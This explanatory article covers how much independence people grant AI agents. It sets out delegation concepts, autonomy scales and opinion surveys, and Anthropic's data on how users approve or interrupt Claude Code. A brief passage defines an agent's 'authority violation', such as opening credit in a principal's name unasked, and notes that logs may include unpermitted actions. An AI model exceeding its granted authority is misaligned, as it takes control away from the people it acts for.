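# Autonomy of AI agents: whether people want systems to act independently, and what delegating goals to them involves

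## What does it mean to delegate a goal to an AI agent?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A chatbot can suggest a flight and leave a person to decide what to do next, while an agent can also log in to the airline's website and buy the ticket. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and negotiate with suppliers, and individuals use them to shop, sort email and plan travel. In each case, the user hands over some of the decisions along with the work.

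The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) gives two current definitions. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes systems in which the language model directs its own processes and use of tools. Both definitions require independence, so a system that waited for permission at every click would hardly count as an agent. This makes them awkward to use when studying how much independence people want. A simpler definition, in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), requires only that the system have tools it can use to act, and leaves open how independently it does so.

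Users share this confusion. Lassiter and Bent report a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what their agents could do and when they themselves had to step in. Some hesitated to type a request because they could not tell how far the agent would go in carrying it out.

In economics, an agent is someone who acts for a person or organisation, called the principal. The principal of an AI agent is not always the one who types the instructions. An employee may instruct an agent on a company's behalf. One AI agent may also pass part of a job to another, and the principal is still the person or company at the top of the chain.

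Delegation is a principal's transfer of a task or goal to an agent, with some freedom over how to carry it out. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, argues that delegation is more than dividing up a job, because it also assigns authority and responsibility and so makes someone accountable for the outcome. The transfer can be described by its scope and by the agent's authority, discretion and autonomy. Suppose a manager gives an assistant the company card and tells her to restock the stationery cupboard for under £200. The scope of the delegation is the systems, data and actions it covers, here the card and the supplier's website. Her authority is what the manager permits her to do or decide, which is to spend under £200. Her discretion is the set of choices the instruction leaves to her, such as which pens to buy. Her autonomy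 is how far she acts without anyone else's involvement, which depends on whether the manager wants to see the basket before the assistant pays.

Delegation in this sense does not turn the agent into the owner of anything. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which proposes a right for account holders to act on online platforms through software, makes the permission revocable and limits it to what the account holder could already do herself. She also remains the party to the contract. (Who is legally responsible when things go wrong is a separate matter.)

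*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) distinguishes agency loss from authority violations. An agent causes agency loss when it serves its principal poorly while staying within its authority, and commits an authority violation when it exceeds that authority. For example, an assistant who buys bad pens for her company causes agency loss. If she opens a credit account in the company's name without authorization, she commits an authority violation, even if the pens she buys are good.

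### Ordering a step and giving a goal

Delegating a goal to an AI agent means specifying a result and letting the agent decide how to achieve it, as when a person says "Get me a refund." An instruction like "Send this email" delegates a single step. The person has already chosen the words, the recipient and the action, so the agent can fail only by doing it badly.

A person who asks an agent to get a refund from a shop first hands over the choice of means. The agent may write to the shop, fill in a returns form or dispute the charge with the bank, and some of these would annoy a person who shops there every week. The agent also has to decide what the goal means, including whether store credit counts as a refund. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from a goal to its result into four stages: interpreting the goal, breaking it into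 sub-goals, turning those into tasks and executing the tasks. At low autonomy, the agent has primary responsibility only for executing the tasks. As autonomy rises, it takes on primary responsibility for earlier stages, until it interprets the goal itself, though the human still owns the goal.

In practice, people seem to keep more of the planning than the execution when they delegate. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) and 20% of the execution decisions. These figures come from a classifier applied to the transcripts. Programming may also be a special case, since users can often check the result by running it.

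To pursue the refund, the agent also needs access to the order history, probably the email account and perhaps the bank's website, each of which contains much that has nothing to do with the refund. The agent can also make commitments on the customer's behalf. If it accepts a voucher in full settlement, or agrees to post the goods back by Friday, the shop will expect the customer to honour that.

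Finally, the principal hands over the judgement of when to stop or ask. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) distinguish checkpoints from escalations. A checkpoint is a pause that the designer fixes in advance, whatever the agent has produced. An escalation occurs when the agent determines that it should not go on alone. In its specification for model behaviour, OpenAI (2025) directs the assistant to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate.

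Anthropic found that Claude Code stops most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to seek approval before an action (11%). Its questions are therefore more often about how to do the task than about whether it has permission. Anthropic concedes that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. A user who relies on the agent to ask can't easily check this, because a question it should have asked but didn't leaves no obvious trace.

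### Capability, permission, autonomy and reversibility

Discussions of autonomous agents often fail to distinguish four things that can vary separately: what a system can do, what its principal permits it to do, what it does without supervision, and whether anyone can undo its actions.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes agency, the capacity to act, from autonomy, the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". Agency depends on the agent's tools. In the paper's example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator can do very little but may run unsupervised in the background all day, while an agent with many powerful tools may consult its user constantly.

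Trumpler and colleagues distinguish authority, which determines which decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, which reflects how independently it makes them in practice. For example, a user can authorise an agent to spend €1,000 but watch every click, or let an agent that may only read the news run unwatched all night.

Researchers disagree about what determines an agent's autonomy. Feng and colleagues treat it as a decision the developer makes. Anthropic treats it as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped jointly by the model's behaviour, the user's style of oversight and the product's design. Anthropic's view better accounts for settings that users can change. A developer may design an agent to ask before every action, but a user who switches on auto-approve, which removes those permission prompts, makes the same agent much more autonomous. Anthropic also argues that models can handle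 more autonomy than they exercise in practice, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang".

Safin and Balta argue that whether a human must approve a payment is a question about autonomy, while how hard the payment is to undo depends on the tool and the system that receives it. A non-refundable ticket, for example, remains non-refundable even if a human approves the purchase. Because they treat reversibility as a property of the action, their scale of agency places drafts and pending records, which are easy to roll back, one level below payments and final submissions.

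Safin and Balta also think that independence between the dimensions has practical limits. With fewer people around to catch mistakes, an agent can work reliably only if its reach is small enough for the model to manage alone. An agent that scans new legislation all day and can only read is viable at high autonomy, but one that files contracts all day is much harder to defend. Their view is compatible with Feng and colleagues' claim that a developer can set the two dimensions separately, but it implies that many of the possible settings are bad.

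### Five levels, and one trip

Graded scales of automation are old. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles, and the car industry has its own levels for automated driving. Feng and colleagues' scale has become a common reference for AI agents. The ARC framework uses it to sort agents by risk, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) uses it to classify deployed products.

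The scale defines five levels by the user's role. An operator (L1) does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator (L2) shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over its part at any time. A consultant (L3) supplies preferences and expertise while the agent plans and executes most tasks. An approver (L4) hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, and can specify beforehand which actions need approval. An observer (L5) can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

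Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a research report, keeping the model, tools and environment the same. A request that involves money shows the differences more clearly. For example, a traveller might ask an agent to book a trip to a three-day conference in Lisbon for under €900. The agent has a browser and can fill in forms. The money is always the traveller's, so "who pays" means who makes the payment.

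| User's role | Who chooses | Who pays | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 Operator | The traveller. The agent suggests searches and summarises hotel reviews on request. | The traveller types in the card number. | The traveller; the agent does nothing without a request or an approval. |
| L2 Collaborator | Both. The traveller might take the flights and leave the hotel to the agent. | Whoever has that part of the plan. | The traveller, who can take over halfway through the checkout and finish by hand. |
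| L3 Consultant | Mostly the agent, after asking whether the traveller prefers an early flight or an extra night. | The agent, once the traveller signs off the purchase. | The traveller can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take the controls. |
| L4 Approver | The agent. The traveller sees a finished booking and says yes or no. | The agent, with approval where the traveller's conditions call for it. | The traveller, by refusing approval. |
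| L5 Observer | The agent. | The agent, from a stored card. | The traveller, with an off-switch that ends the whole run. |

The agent's ability is the same in every row. At L4, much depends on the conditions for requiring approval. A traveller who asks to approve any single payment above €300 will not be consulted about a non-refundable hotel at €280. At L5, the off-switch stops further purchases but does not recover a fare already paid. Feng and colleagues suggest that the risks of L5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They defend it mainly where a user's intervention would make the result worse or where a closed environment contains the consequences, and neither is true of booking a trip.

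The meanings of the labels have already begun to change. In Feng and colleagues' version, the L5 user can only switch the agent off, while in Safin and Balta's adaptation the human "monitors and can intervene". Two products with the same rating could therefore give their users quite different powers.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme from ExxonMobil that starts from what the organisation permits instead of the user's role. It rates each system once for what it can technically do (C1 to C5) and once for the autonomy the company allows it (A1 to A5). The capability rating limits the autonomy rating. Reviewers then assess whether the risk at a given autonomy level is acceptable, considering reversibility and who would be accountable, and lower the level until it is. If the risk is too high even at A1, where a human invokes every task,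 the system goes back for redesign.

Two deployed systems are allowed less autonomy than they are capable of. One finds and repairs missing data from drilling sensors. Zheng and colleagues rate it C4, capable of carrying out open-ended workflows from a goal, but the company runs it at A3, under supervision, because an unchecked repair job can corrupt the systems that depend on the data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is capable of acting (C3), but the company only lets it advise (A2), because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well. The company is describing its own systems and gives no figures on errors or accidents, so these examples show that an organisation can apply the scheme, but not whether the scheme prevents harm.

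The level numbers in the two schemes do not correspond. An A2 system takes no actions, while an L2 collaborator does part of the work. At A4, people set the goal and the limits in advance and approve nothing along the way, so an A4 agent would buy the Lisbon ticket without asking. An L4 agent would ask first if it treated the purchase as consequential.

Zheng and colleagues criticize earlier schemes for often conflating capability with permission. This is only partly fair to Feng and colleagues, who explicitly say that a capable agent can operate at a low level of autonomy. The criticism applies more to their proposed test, in which an evaluator runs the agent with no help, adds user involvement until the agent passes, and assigns the level from the help it needed. An agent that succeeds alone gets L5, even if its developer intends it to ask permission for everything. The test measures how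 little help an agent needs, so someone must still decide separately how much freedom to give it.

### What people say, do and authorise

There are three kinds of evidence about how much independence people want agents to have. Surveys and interviews record what people say, including how involved they would like to be. Usage logs record what they do, such as how long they let an agent run and how often they interrupt it. Permissions, settings and contracts record what they authorise agents to do.

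Someone may tell an interviewer that she wants to approve every purchase, then turn off the prompts within a week because they slow her down. Her answer does not predict her behaviour, but it may still be true, since she could dislike the prompts and still want the control. Usage logs reflect the product's design as well as the user's wishes. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, so a new user's habit of approving each one may partly reflect that setting, as Anthropic acknowledges. The company also cannot see whether its customers have staff who review an agent's work afterwards.

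Authorisations are also imperfect evidence of delegation. An IT department may grant them on behalf of people who never see the authorisation screen, and an agent may hold a permission for months without using it. Spending is even weaker evidence, because a company can pay for a capable agent and only let it give advice. An agent's actions don't reliably show what it was authorised to do either, because a log may include actions that nobody permitted.

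## Do people say they want AI systems to act on their own?

Most people tell pollsters that they want AI to help them and a person to keep the final say. On any particular task, usually between a tenth and a third would let a system act without anyone checking. That share depends heavily on the stakes, the wording of the question and how much the respondent already uses AI.

Americans are wary of AI in general. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. In Pew's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), about six in ten said they would like more control over the use of AI in their own lives, but 73% would let AI assist them at least a little with day-to-day activities. These two answers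 are compatible, since a person can want help with a task without wanting to give up the decisions in it.

Some of the control people want is over how others use AI. In a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 adults, 63% wanted more say over whether AI is used in their health care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *53% of US adults feel they have no say*. A patient who wants more say over her hospital's use of AI might still be happy for her own agent to book the appointment.

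General questions about AI also reveal little about people's views on agents, because few people have agents in mind when they answer. In *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults which type of AI first came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while 8% mentioned robots or science fiction and fewer than 0.5% mentioned AI agents.

Two polls from the summer of 2026 asked more directly about AI acting alone. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 US adults between 5 July and 1 August about decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision. More would accept AI as an assistant to a human decision-maker (34% for hiring and 26% for parole), but between 45%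 and 54% said AI should have no role at all. Most respondents (72%) had used at least one major AI tool.

YouGov surveyed 1,126 US adult citizens between 26 and 29 June and asked what they would let AI do without human review or oversight. The most popular tasks were negotiating the price of a major purchase and handling phone calls and messages, which 28% would definitely or probably allow. At the other extreme, 65% said they definitely would not let AI fly a passenger plane they were on.

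Both polls drew on people who had signed up to take online surveys, whereas Pew recruits its panel by random sampling. Pollsters can weight an opt-in sample to match the population on traits such as age and education, but people who volunteer for online surveys may still be more comfortable with technology than the general public. If so, these figures overstate the public's willingness. For a majority of Americans to want AI to decide who gets parole, the polls would have to understate support by a very large margin.

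### Deciding for people and deciding about them

In the Rutgers questions, the principal would be an employer, bank or parole board delegating a decision to AI, and the respondent might have to live with the result. In YouGov's question about negotiating a purchase, the respondent is the principal, and can choose the task and dismiss the agent.

People seem more reluctant when AI would have power over them. In the YouGov survey, 55% definitely would not let AI decide whether they get a job they applied for, and 61% of workers definitely would not let it decide whether they or a coworker is laid off. Qazinform's *15% of Americans would work for an AI boss, new study* reports Quinnipiac University's finding that 80% of Americans would be unwilling to have an AI program as their direct supervisor. People may object partly because they could not opt out. Someone who dislikes shopping agents can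 choose not to use one, but a job applicant has no such choice and may not know that AI is involved. In the Rutgers survey, 76% said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, and fewer than 6% disagreed.

But the respondent's role can't be the whole explanation. YouGov's respondents were just as opposed to letting AI represent them in a legal dispute, where it would be acting for them, as to letting it decide whether they are hired (55% definitely would not in each case). And 25% would let AI decide their mortgage or loan application, nearly as many as would let it negotiate for them.

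The stakes seem to matter at least as much. CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) describes a survey of 2,500 US adults in March 2026. Respondents were comfortable with AI doing impersonal or boring tasks such as proofreading, and less comfortable with it doing their taxes, handling their finances or diagnosing an illness. People often delegate their taxes and finances to accountants and advisers, so the discomfort is not with delegation itself.

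Survey results also depend on which answers people can choose from. A quarter of YouGov's respondents would accept an AI decision about their loan, but fewer than a tenth of the Rutgers respondents would let AI make the final call on loans. Some of the gap arises because YouGov counted people who said "probably". The Rutgers researchers also recorded whether people would accept AI as an assistant, and some who would tolerate an unsupervised decision presumably prefer a supervised one when it is an option. When Quinnipiac asked about a scenario in which AI read medical scans more accurately than humans, 81% still wanted both AI and a human opinion, and 3% would rely on AI alone.

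### Would people let an agent shop for them?

Retailers and payment companies have commissioned many surveys on whether people would let AI agents buy things for them. The share who say they would ranges from 9% to 69%.

Gartner (2026), a business research firm, surveyed 322 US consumers in January. The share who would let AI make the purchase decision peaked at 11%, for low-stakes categories such as household supplies. About three in ten would let it narrow down the choices. Yet in a survey by the marketing agency Croud, 69% of Americans said they would let AI buy something for them without their approving the transaction, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* (2026).

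Much of this difference comes from what the questions asked. Someone who would let an agent reorder her usual toothpaste could say yes to Croud, because the agent buys something without asking her. She could also tell Gartner that she wouldn't let AI make the purchase decision, because she had already chosen the toothpaste herself. In the terms of the previous section, she would give the agent authority to spend but almost no discretion.

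Differences in wording do not fully explain why the surveys disagree, though. Chain Store Age reports that six in ten consumers in a Visa survey would not let AI spend any amount without approval, which is hard to reconcile with Croud's seven in ten. Visa, which has an interest in the result as a payment network, also found more trust in shopping agents backed by a bank (36%) or a payment network (35%) than in independent ones (28%).

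Many people who would let an AI agent choose a purchase apparently still want to pay for it themselves. The consultancy Accenture surveyed 25,590 consumers in 16 countries, according to Blockport's *74% Trust AI to Shop, 9% Allow Fully Autonomous Purchases*. Chain Store Age reports that 32% would let an agent make the final choice within limits such as price, as long as they made the payment themselves, while only 9% would let it both shop and complete the purchase.

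People seem somewhat more willing to let an agent shop for them if they can return what it buys. Retail Dive reports on a survey by RTB House, another marketing firm, in which 42% of American millennials said they would let an agent buy items within a $250 budget if they could return them within seven days. About a third would do so without the return window.

Most of the people who gave these answers have never made the kind of purchase they were asked about. Chain Store Age reports that in surveys by Radial, a logistics company, 58% of consumers were open to ordering through an AI assistant but only 6% had done it. The other 52% may have answered sincerely, since the shops they use may not offer the option. But people who imagined an agent that works well may feel differently if a real one makes mistakes, such as ordering the wrong size.

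Even questions about past behaviour can mislead. The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents* reports that 68% of 2,026 US adults use an AI agent at least weekly for a personal task. That is hard to believe, because Pew found in February 2026 that only 49% of adults use AI chatbots at all. Many respondents probably counted ordinary chatbots as agents. SEON, which sells fraud prevention, also found that half of respondents are uncomfortable with an agent using their card details. This finding may have the same problem, since some of them may never have used a system that could pay for anything.

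The largest claim about actual delegation comes from *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026), by the accounting and consulting firm EY. Of the more than 18,000 people it covers in 23 markets, 16% said that in the past six months they had used AI that acts on their behalf without human intervention. This included 10% who had used agents to buy products, 11% who had let AI carry out banking tasks, and 9% who had ridden in a self-driving vehicle. Someone who rides in a robotaxi lets a machine drive, but does not delegate a goal to it in the way that someone asking an agent to find and buy a sofa does. The figures are also self-reported, and a customer with a scheduled grocery order may not know whether AI is involved.

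EY gave people ten scenarios and let them choose between AI that acts autonomously, AI as an assistant, and no AI. More people chose the assistant than the autonomous version in all ten. The gap was smallest for resolving customer service or billing issues, where 34% preferred autonomy and 41% an assistant. For buying household items online, 19% preferred autonomy and 46% an assistant, and for investment decisions, 14% preferred autonomy and 53% an assistant. EY concludes that people will accept autonomous AI and that the only question is how fast acceptance will spread, but its figures support this much less strongly than its tone suggests.

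EY also asked what benefits people expect when organisations use AI. Faster service and lower prices were the most common answers, at 57% each, while only 25% chose having fewer decisions to make. Seven in ten agreed that human oversight remains essential. EY's survey figures deserve more weight than its commentary, because it advises companies on adopting AI and so has reasons to stress how soon they will need to act.

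### Does using AI make people more willing to let it act?

In a YouGov survey, 52% of people who use AI tools at least daily said they would let AI negotiate a major purchase without oversight, compared with 8% of people who never use them. Answers also differed widely when AI would have power over the respondent, with 59% of workers who use AI daily saying they would let it evaluate their job performance, compared with 8% of those who never use it.

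Daily users may have learned from experience that AI is usually reliable, or people who were already comfortable delegating to AI may have become daily users. Both could be true, and a survey taken at a single moment can't separate the two explanations.

According to Rutgers, the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026. But the share with confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at 46%, and the share who described themselves as angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. This is rough evidence that use alone does not make people much more trusting. Daily users were also nearly as likely to be worried (48%) as Americans in general (50%).

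This counts against a strong effect of experience, but not decisively. Bad news about AI could have offset the effect of good experiences. Some of the new users were also reluctant, since 31% of employed adults say their job requires them to use AI. And a person can distrust AI companies but still be happy to let an agent negotiate the price of a car.

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. People who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task. The difference was 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 4, after adjusting for trust, general attitude to AI and other factors. How often people used language models in general made no clear difference. This fits the idea that people learn task by task what they can hand over. But people also tend to try AI first on the tasks they least mind giving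 up, which would produce the same pattern. If successful use raises trust, adjusting for trust would also hide part of the effect of experience.

Experience with AI seems to matter little for some chores. EY reports that over a third of people who do not use AI would trust autonomous AI to resolve customer service issues, about the same as the share of all respondents who preferred it (34%).

Self-selection most likely accounts for a good part of YouGov's gap, though measuring how much would require following the same people from before they started using AI. If experience does make people more willing, better understanding of AI is probably not the reason. When the Rutgers researchers asked people to judge 12 statements about AI, daily users averaged 49% correct and the whole sample 48%, although 82% of daily users said they understood the basics.

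### Which parts of their jobs would workers hand over?

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) asked people about their own jobs, which they know better than hypothetical shopping agents. It surveyed 1,500 US workers between January and May 2025 about 844 computer-based tasks in 104 occupations. Workers rated only tasks they were familiar with, after a short spoken interview about their work and after considering whether they enjoyed the task and feared for their jobs. Separately, 52 AI experts rated how far existing agents could do the same tasks.

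Shao and colleagues asked workers how much they would want AI to do a task for them if it could do the task completely. For 46.1% of tasks, the average answer was above the midpoint of a five-point scale. Only about 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6% averaged 2 or less. Among answers at or above the midpoint, the most common reason was to free up time for high-value work (69%).

The researchers introduced the Human Agency Scale to describe how people and agents might share a task. A higher number means more human involvement, the reverse of Feng and colleagues' levels of autonomy.

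| Level | Division of work | Writing a monthly sales report |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The agent handles the task entirely on its own. | The agent gathers the figures, writes the report and sends it. |
| H2 | The agent needs minimal human input to perform at its best. | The worker mentions that one large order was a one-off. |
| H3 | Human and agent are equal partners and do better together than either alone. | The agent analyses the figures, and the worker explains them. |
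| H4 | The agent needs human input to complete the task. | The agent drafts sections, but cannot finish until the worker supplies the reasons behind the figures. |
| H5 | The agent cannot function without continuous human involvement. | The worker writes the report and directs the agent throughout. |

Equal partnership (H3) was the dominant choice of workers in 47 of the 104 occupations, more than any other level but less than half. Editors were the only occupation in which workers mostly chose H5.

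For 47.5% of tasks, workers chose more human involvement than the experts considered technically necessary. The two groups agreed on 26.9%. For the remaining quarter or so, workers chose less human involvement than the experts did, so some workers would hand over tasks that the experts thought agents couldn't yet manage alone.

Workers placed each task on this scale by saying how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which may differ from how much they want. A bookkeeper who thinks agents make too many mistakes will answer that considerable collaboration is needed, even if she would be glad to stop handling invoices. The separate question about whether workers want AI to do the task is a better guide to desire, and answers to it were split fairly evenly.

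The survey also predates more than a year of rapid improvement in agents, so workers may now think less collaboration is needed, or may have become more anxious about their jobs. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may hold back honest answers for fear of losing work or being watched. Workers who suspect their employer wants to replace them have a reason to say their jobs need a human.

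### Everyday tasks and "bounded autonomy"

Wheeler and colleagues extended this approach beyond paid work. Their study, which ran from April to July 2026, covered 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, from booking travel to coping with emotional distress. Each of the 289 respondents rated one randomly chosen scenario from each area, which gave 2,601 ratings. The main question was how much of the task they would want AI to do if it could do all of it. Respondents also named a price they would pay for the service.

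| Area of life | Average amount AI should do (0 = none, 4 = all) | Median one-time payment |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | $5 |
| Communication | 2.37 | $6.50 |
| Learning | 2.26 | $10 |
| Household | 2.09 | $10 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | $10 |
| Workplace | 1.96 | $15 |
| Physical health | 1.95 | $10 |
| Creative work | 1.93 | $10 |
| Mental health | 1.51 | $5 |

The average ratings for all areas of life except mental health are within half a point of each other, so the area matters less than one might expect. The averages hide disagreement. In personal finance, 17.0% of answers gave AI the entire task and 18.7% gave it none. Across all ratings, the figures were 15.0% and 16.0% respectively.

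The amounts respondents said they would pay for AI help did not match how much automation they wanted. They most wanted AI to take over travel tasks but would pay little for it, and they would pay the most for help at work, where they wanted less automation. People who wanted more automation were more likely to offer some payment, but they didn't offer larger amounts. The payments were hypothetical, and one respondent offered $200,000.

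Wheeler and colleagues then used a regression, adjusted for each person giving nine ratings, to find what predicted a wish for more automation. Trust in the agent was by far the strongest predictor. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with wanting about 0.47 points more automation. People also wanted more automation if they expected to save money, and less if they feared that life would become less exciting or fulfilling, but these associations were much smaller (about 0.07 and 0.08 points). People who wanted AI to take the lead in a human-AI team also wanted more automation, but these two measures capture nearly the same wish.

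Privacy made no difference once the model included the other factors. This is surprising because people reported the most concern about privacy in mental health and personal finance, where they might have the most to lose. People may accept the loss of privacy to get the help. Or people who worry about their data may trust the agent less, in which case the effect of privacy would appear in the model as an effect of trust.

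Respondents who wanted AI to do at least a little of a task also described in their own words how it should do it. The researchers conclude from these answers that people favour "bounded autonomy", in which an agent does much of the work alone but a human keeps authority over the important decisions. One respondent wanted an agent to find times for an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming", and another wanted an agent to cancel a subscription and then show proof that it had.

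The counts are less convincing than the examples. In 48.0% of the 2,156 usable answers, people asked AI to carry out the task or produce the result, and in 66.2% they asked for help or collaboration. Some answers included both requests. Only 8.8% included an explicit right to review, approve or override what the AI did. Nobody had asked these people about oversight, so many may have taken it for granted. Still, most respondents did not explicitly ask for bounded autonomy, which is the researchers' interpretation of a mixed set of answers.

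On a five-point scale, respondents trusted a human-AI team (3.43) about as much as a human worker (3.41), and both more than an AI agent working alone (3.02). The sample was unusually favorable toward AI, since 62% had a positive attitude to it and most used language models often. People who are less keen on AI would probably set tighter limits on agents.

### Why do people keep control?

Distrust is the most obvious reason. In Shao and colleagues' interviews, 28% of workers expressed fears or negative feelings about using AI in their work. Of these, 45% doubted its accuracy or reliability, 23% feared for their jobs and 16% cited a lack of human qualities such as a personal touch or creative control. One worker who imagined an AI research assistant said they would still review every answer.

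People also keep tasks because they enjoy them, and a better agent would not change that. Workers in the same study were less willing to automate such tasks. In the arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks got a positive score for automation, and several people wanted help with project management but not with creating anything.

*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared 202 US workers' ratings of 171 familiar tasks with a patent-based index of how far AI could perform or speed up each task. Workers were more likely to associate tasks that scored higher on the index with creativity, happiness and freedom, and lower-scoring tasks with relationships and meeting people in person. If this holds more widely, some of the tasks easiest for companies to automate will be ones that workers would rather keep.

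Older experiments suggest that people want some control even when it doesn't improve the result. In 2015, the psychologists Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described "algorithm aversion". As Wheeler and colleagues summarise it, people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it still did better than humans. But Wheeler and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Logg, Minson and Moore in which people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person. Other research suggests that the type of task explains much of the difference, because people rely less on algorithms for tasks they regard as subjective.

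In a 2018 follow-up, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested a way to overcome the aversion. Participants forecast students' test scores, using either their own forecasts or those of an imperfect algorithm. They were much more willing to use the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. The size of the adjustment they were allowed made little difference, so they seemed to want some control but not to need much.

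Unlike a forecast, which is only advice, an agent takes actions. In a 2025 experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, which Wheeler and colleagues also describe, 248 people used a language-model agent as a daily assistant for tasks such as booking flights and making payments. The quality of the agent's plan and the user's involvement in carrying it out both affected how much people trusted the agent, how well that trust matched its reliability and how well users and agents performed together. But if the 2018 result also holds for agents, people may accept an agent once they have an approval button, even if the button gives them very little influence over what the agent does.

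## How much independence do users give agents in practice?

Users of coding agents often let them act without asking permission, but mostly in short stretches. Experienced users interrupt them more often than beginners do. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which can observe how people use its products, so it covers software work far better than shopping or travel.

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy used data from Claude Code and from the company's API, which other businesses use to build Claude models into their own software. In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions. It recorded how often users interrupted Claude or turned on auto-approve, and timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. In the API data, Anthropic could reliably see only separate tool calls, each a single use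 of a tool, such as editing a file or sending an email. A Claude model labelled nearly a million of these calls for risk, for how independently the agent seemed to be acting and for whether a person was involved.

### How long do agents work between check-ins?

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

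It then fell somewhat from mid-January, so the 45 minutes is the peak of a rare kind of use. Anthropic suggests the drop came partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people came back from the holidays with more narrowly defined work tasks.

Turn length is also an imperfect measure of independence. A faster model, or an agent that splits the job among several helpers, finishes sooner even though nobody is supervising it more closely. Counting the actions that follow each prompt avoids this problem. In its later study of about 400,000 coding sessions, Anthropic found that a prompt led to around 10 actions on average and sometimes over 100. A typical session had about four turns.

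People who knew more about the subject of a task got more work out of each prompt. Claude took about five actions per prompt in sessions where a classifier rated the user a novice at the task, and about 12 where it rated the user an expert. The rating reflects knowledge of the task rather than programming skill, so an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can say exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce. She can leave the agent to write the script because she knows what a correct one would do. Sessions rated intermediate or higher also reached verified success about twice as often as novice sessions, so experts may delegate more because delegation works better for them.

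### Why do approvals and interruptions rise together?

Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

People who trust an agent enough to stop approving its actions also interrupt it more, because turning off the prompts changes how they correct it. If Claude is about to edit the wrong file, a programmer who approves every action can refuse at the prompt, but with auto-approve on, she has to stop Claude while it is working. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

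The explanation is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show how closely people are watching. A user who lets a turn run to its end may have read every line or not been watching at all. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. And many interruptions have nothing to do with catching a mistake. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but they also did so because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), or because they already had enough help to carry on alone (7%).

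Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in auto-approve as a sign of growing trust, but some of the rise may reflect which users stay with the product. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing than most to hand over control from the start. Researchers would have to compare the same users' early and late sessions to measure how much experience changes their use of auto-approve.

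The agent also limits its own independence. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. Some turns are therefore short because Claude stopped to ask, even though the user would have preferred it to keep working.

### What do agents do outside Claude Code?

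On the API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

The first figure is probably too high. Anthropic checked the labels by hand and found that the classifier was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported human involvement when there was none. For instance, an agent may be moderating a customer's message, which then appears in the transcript even though the customer has no control over the agent.

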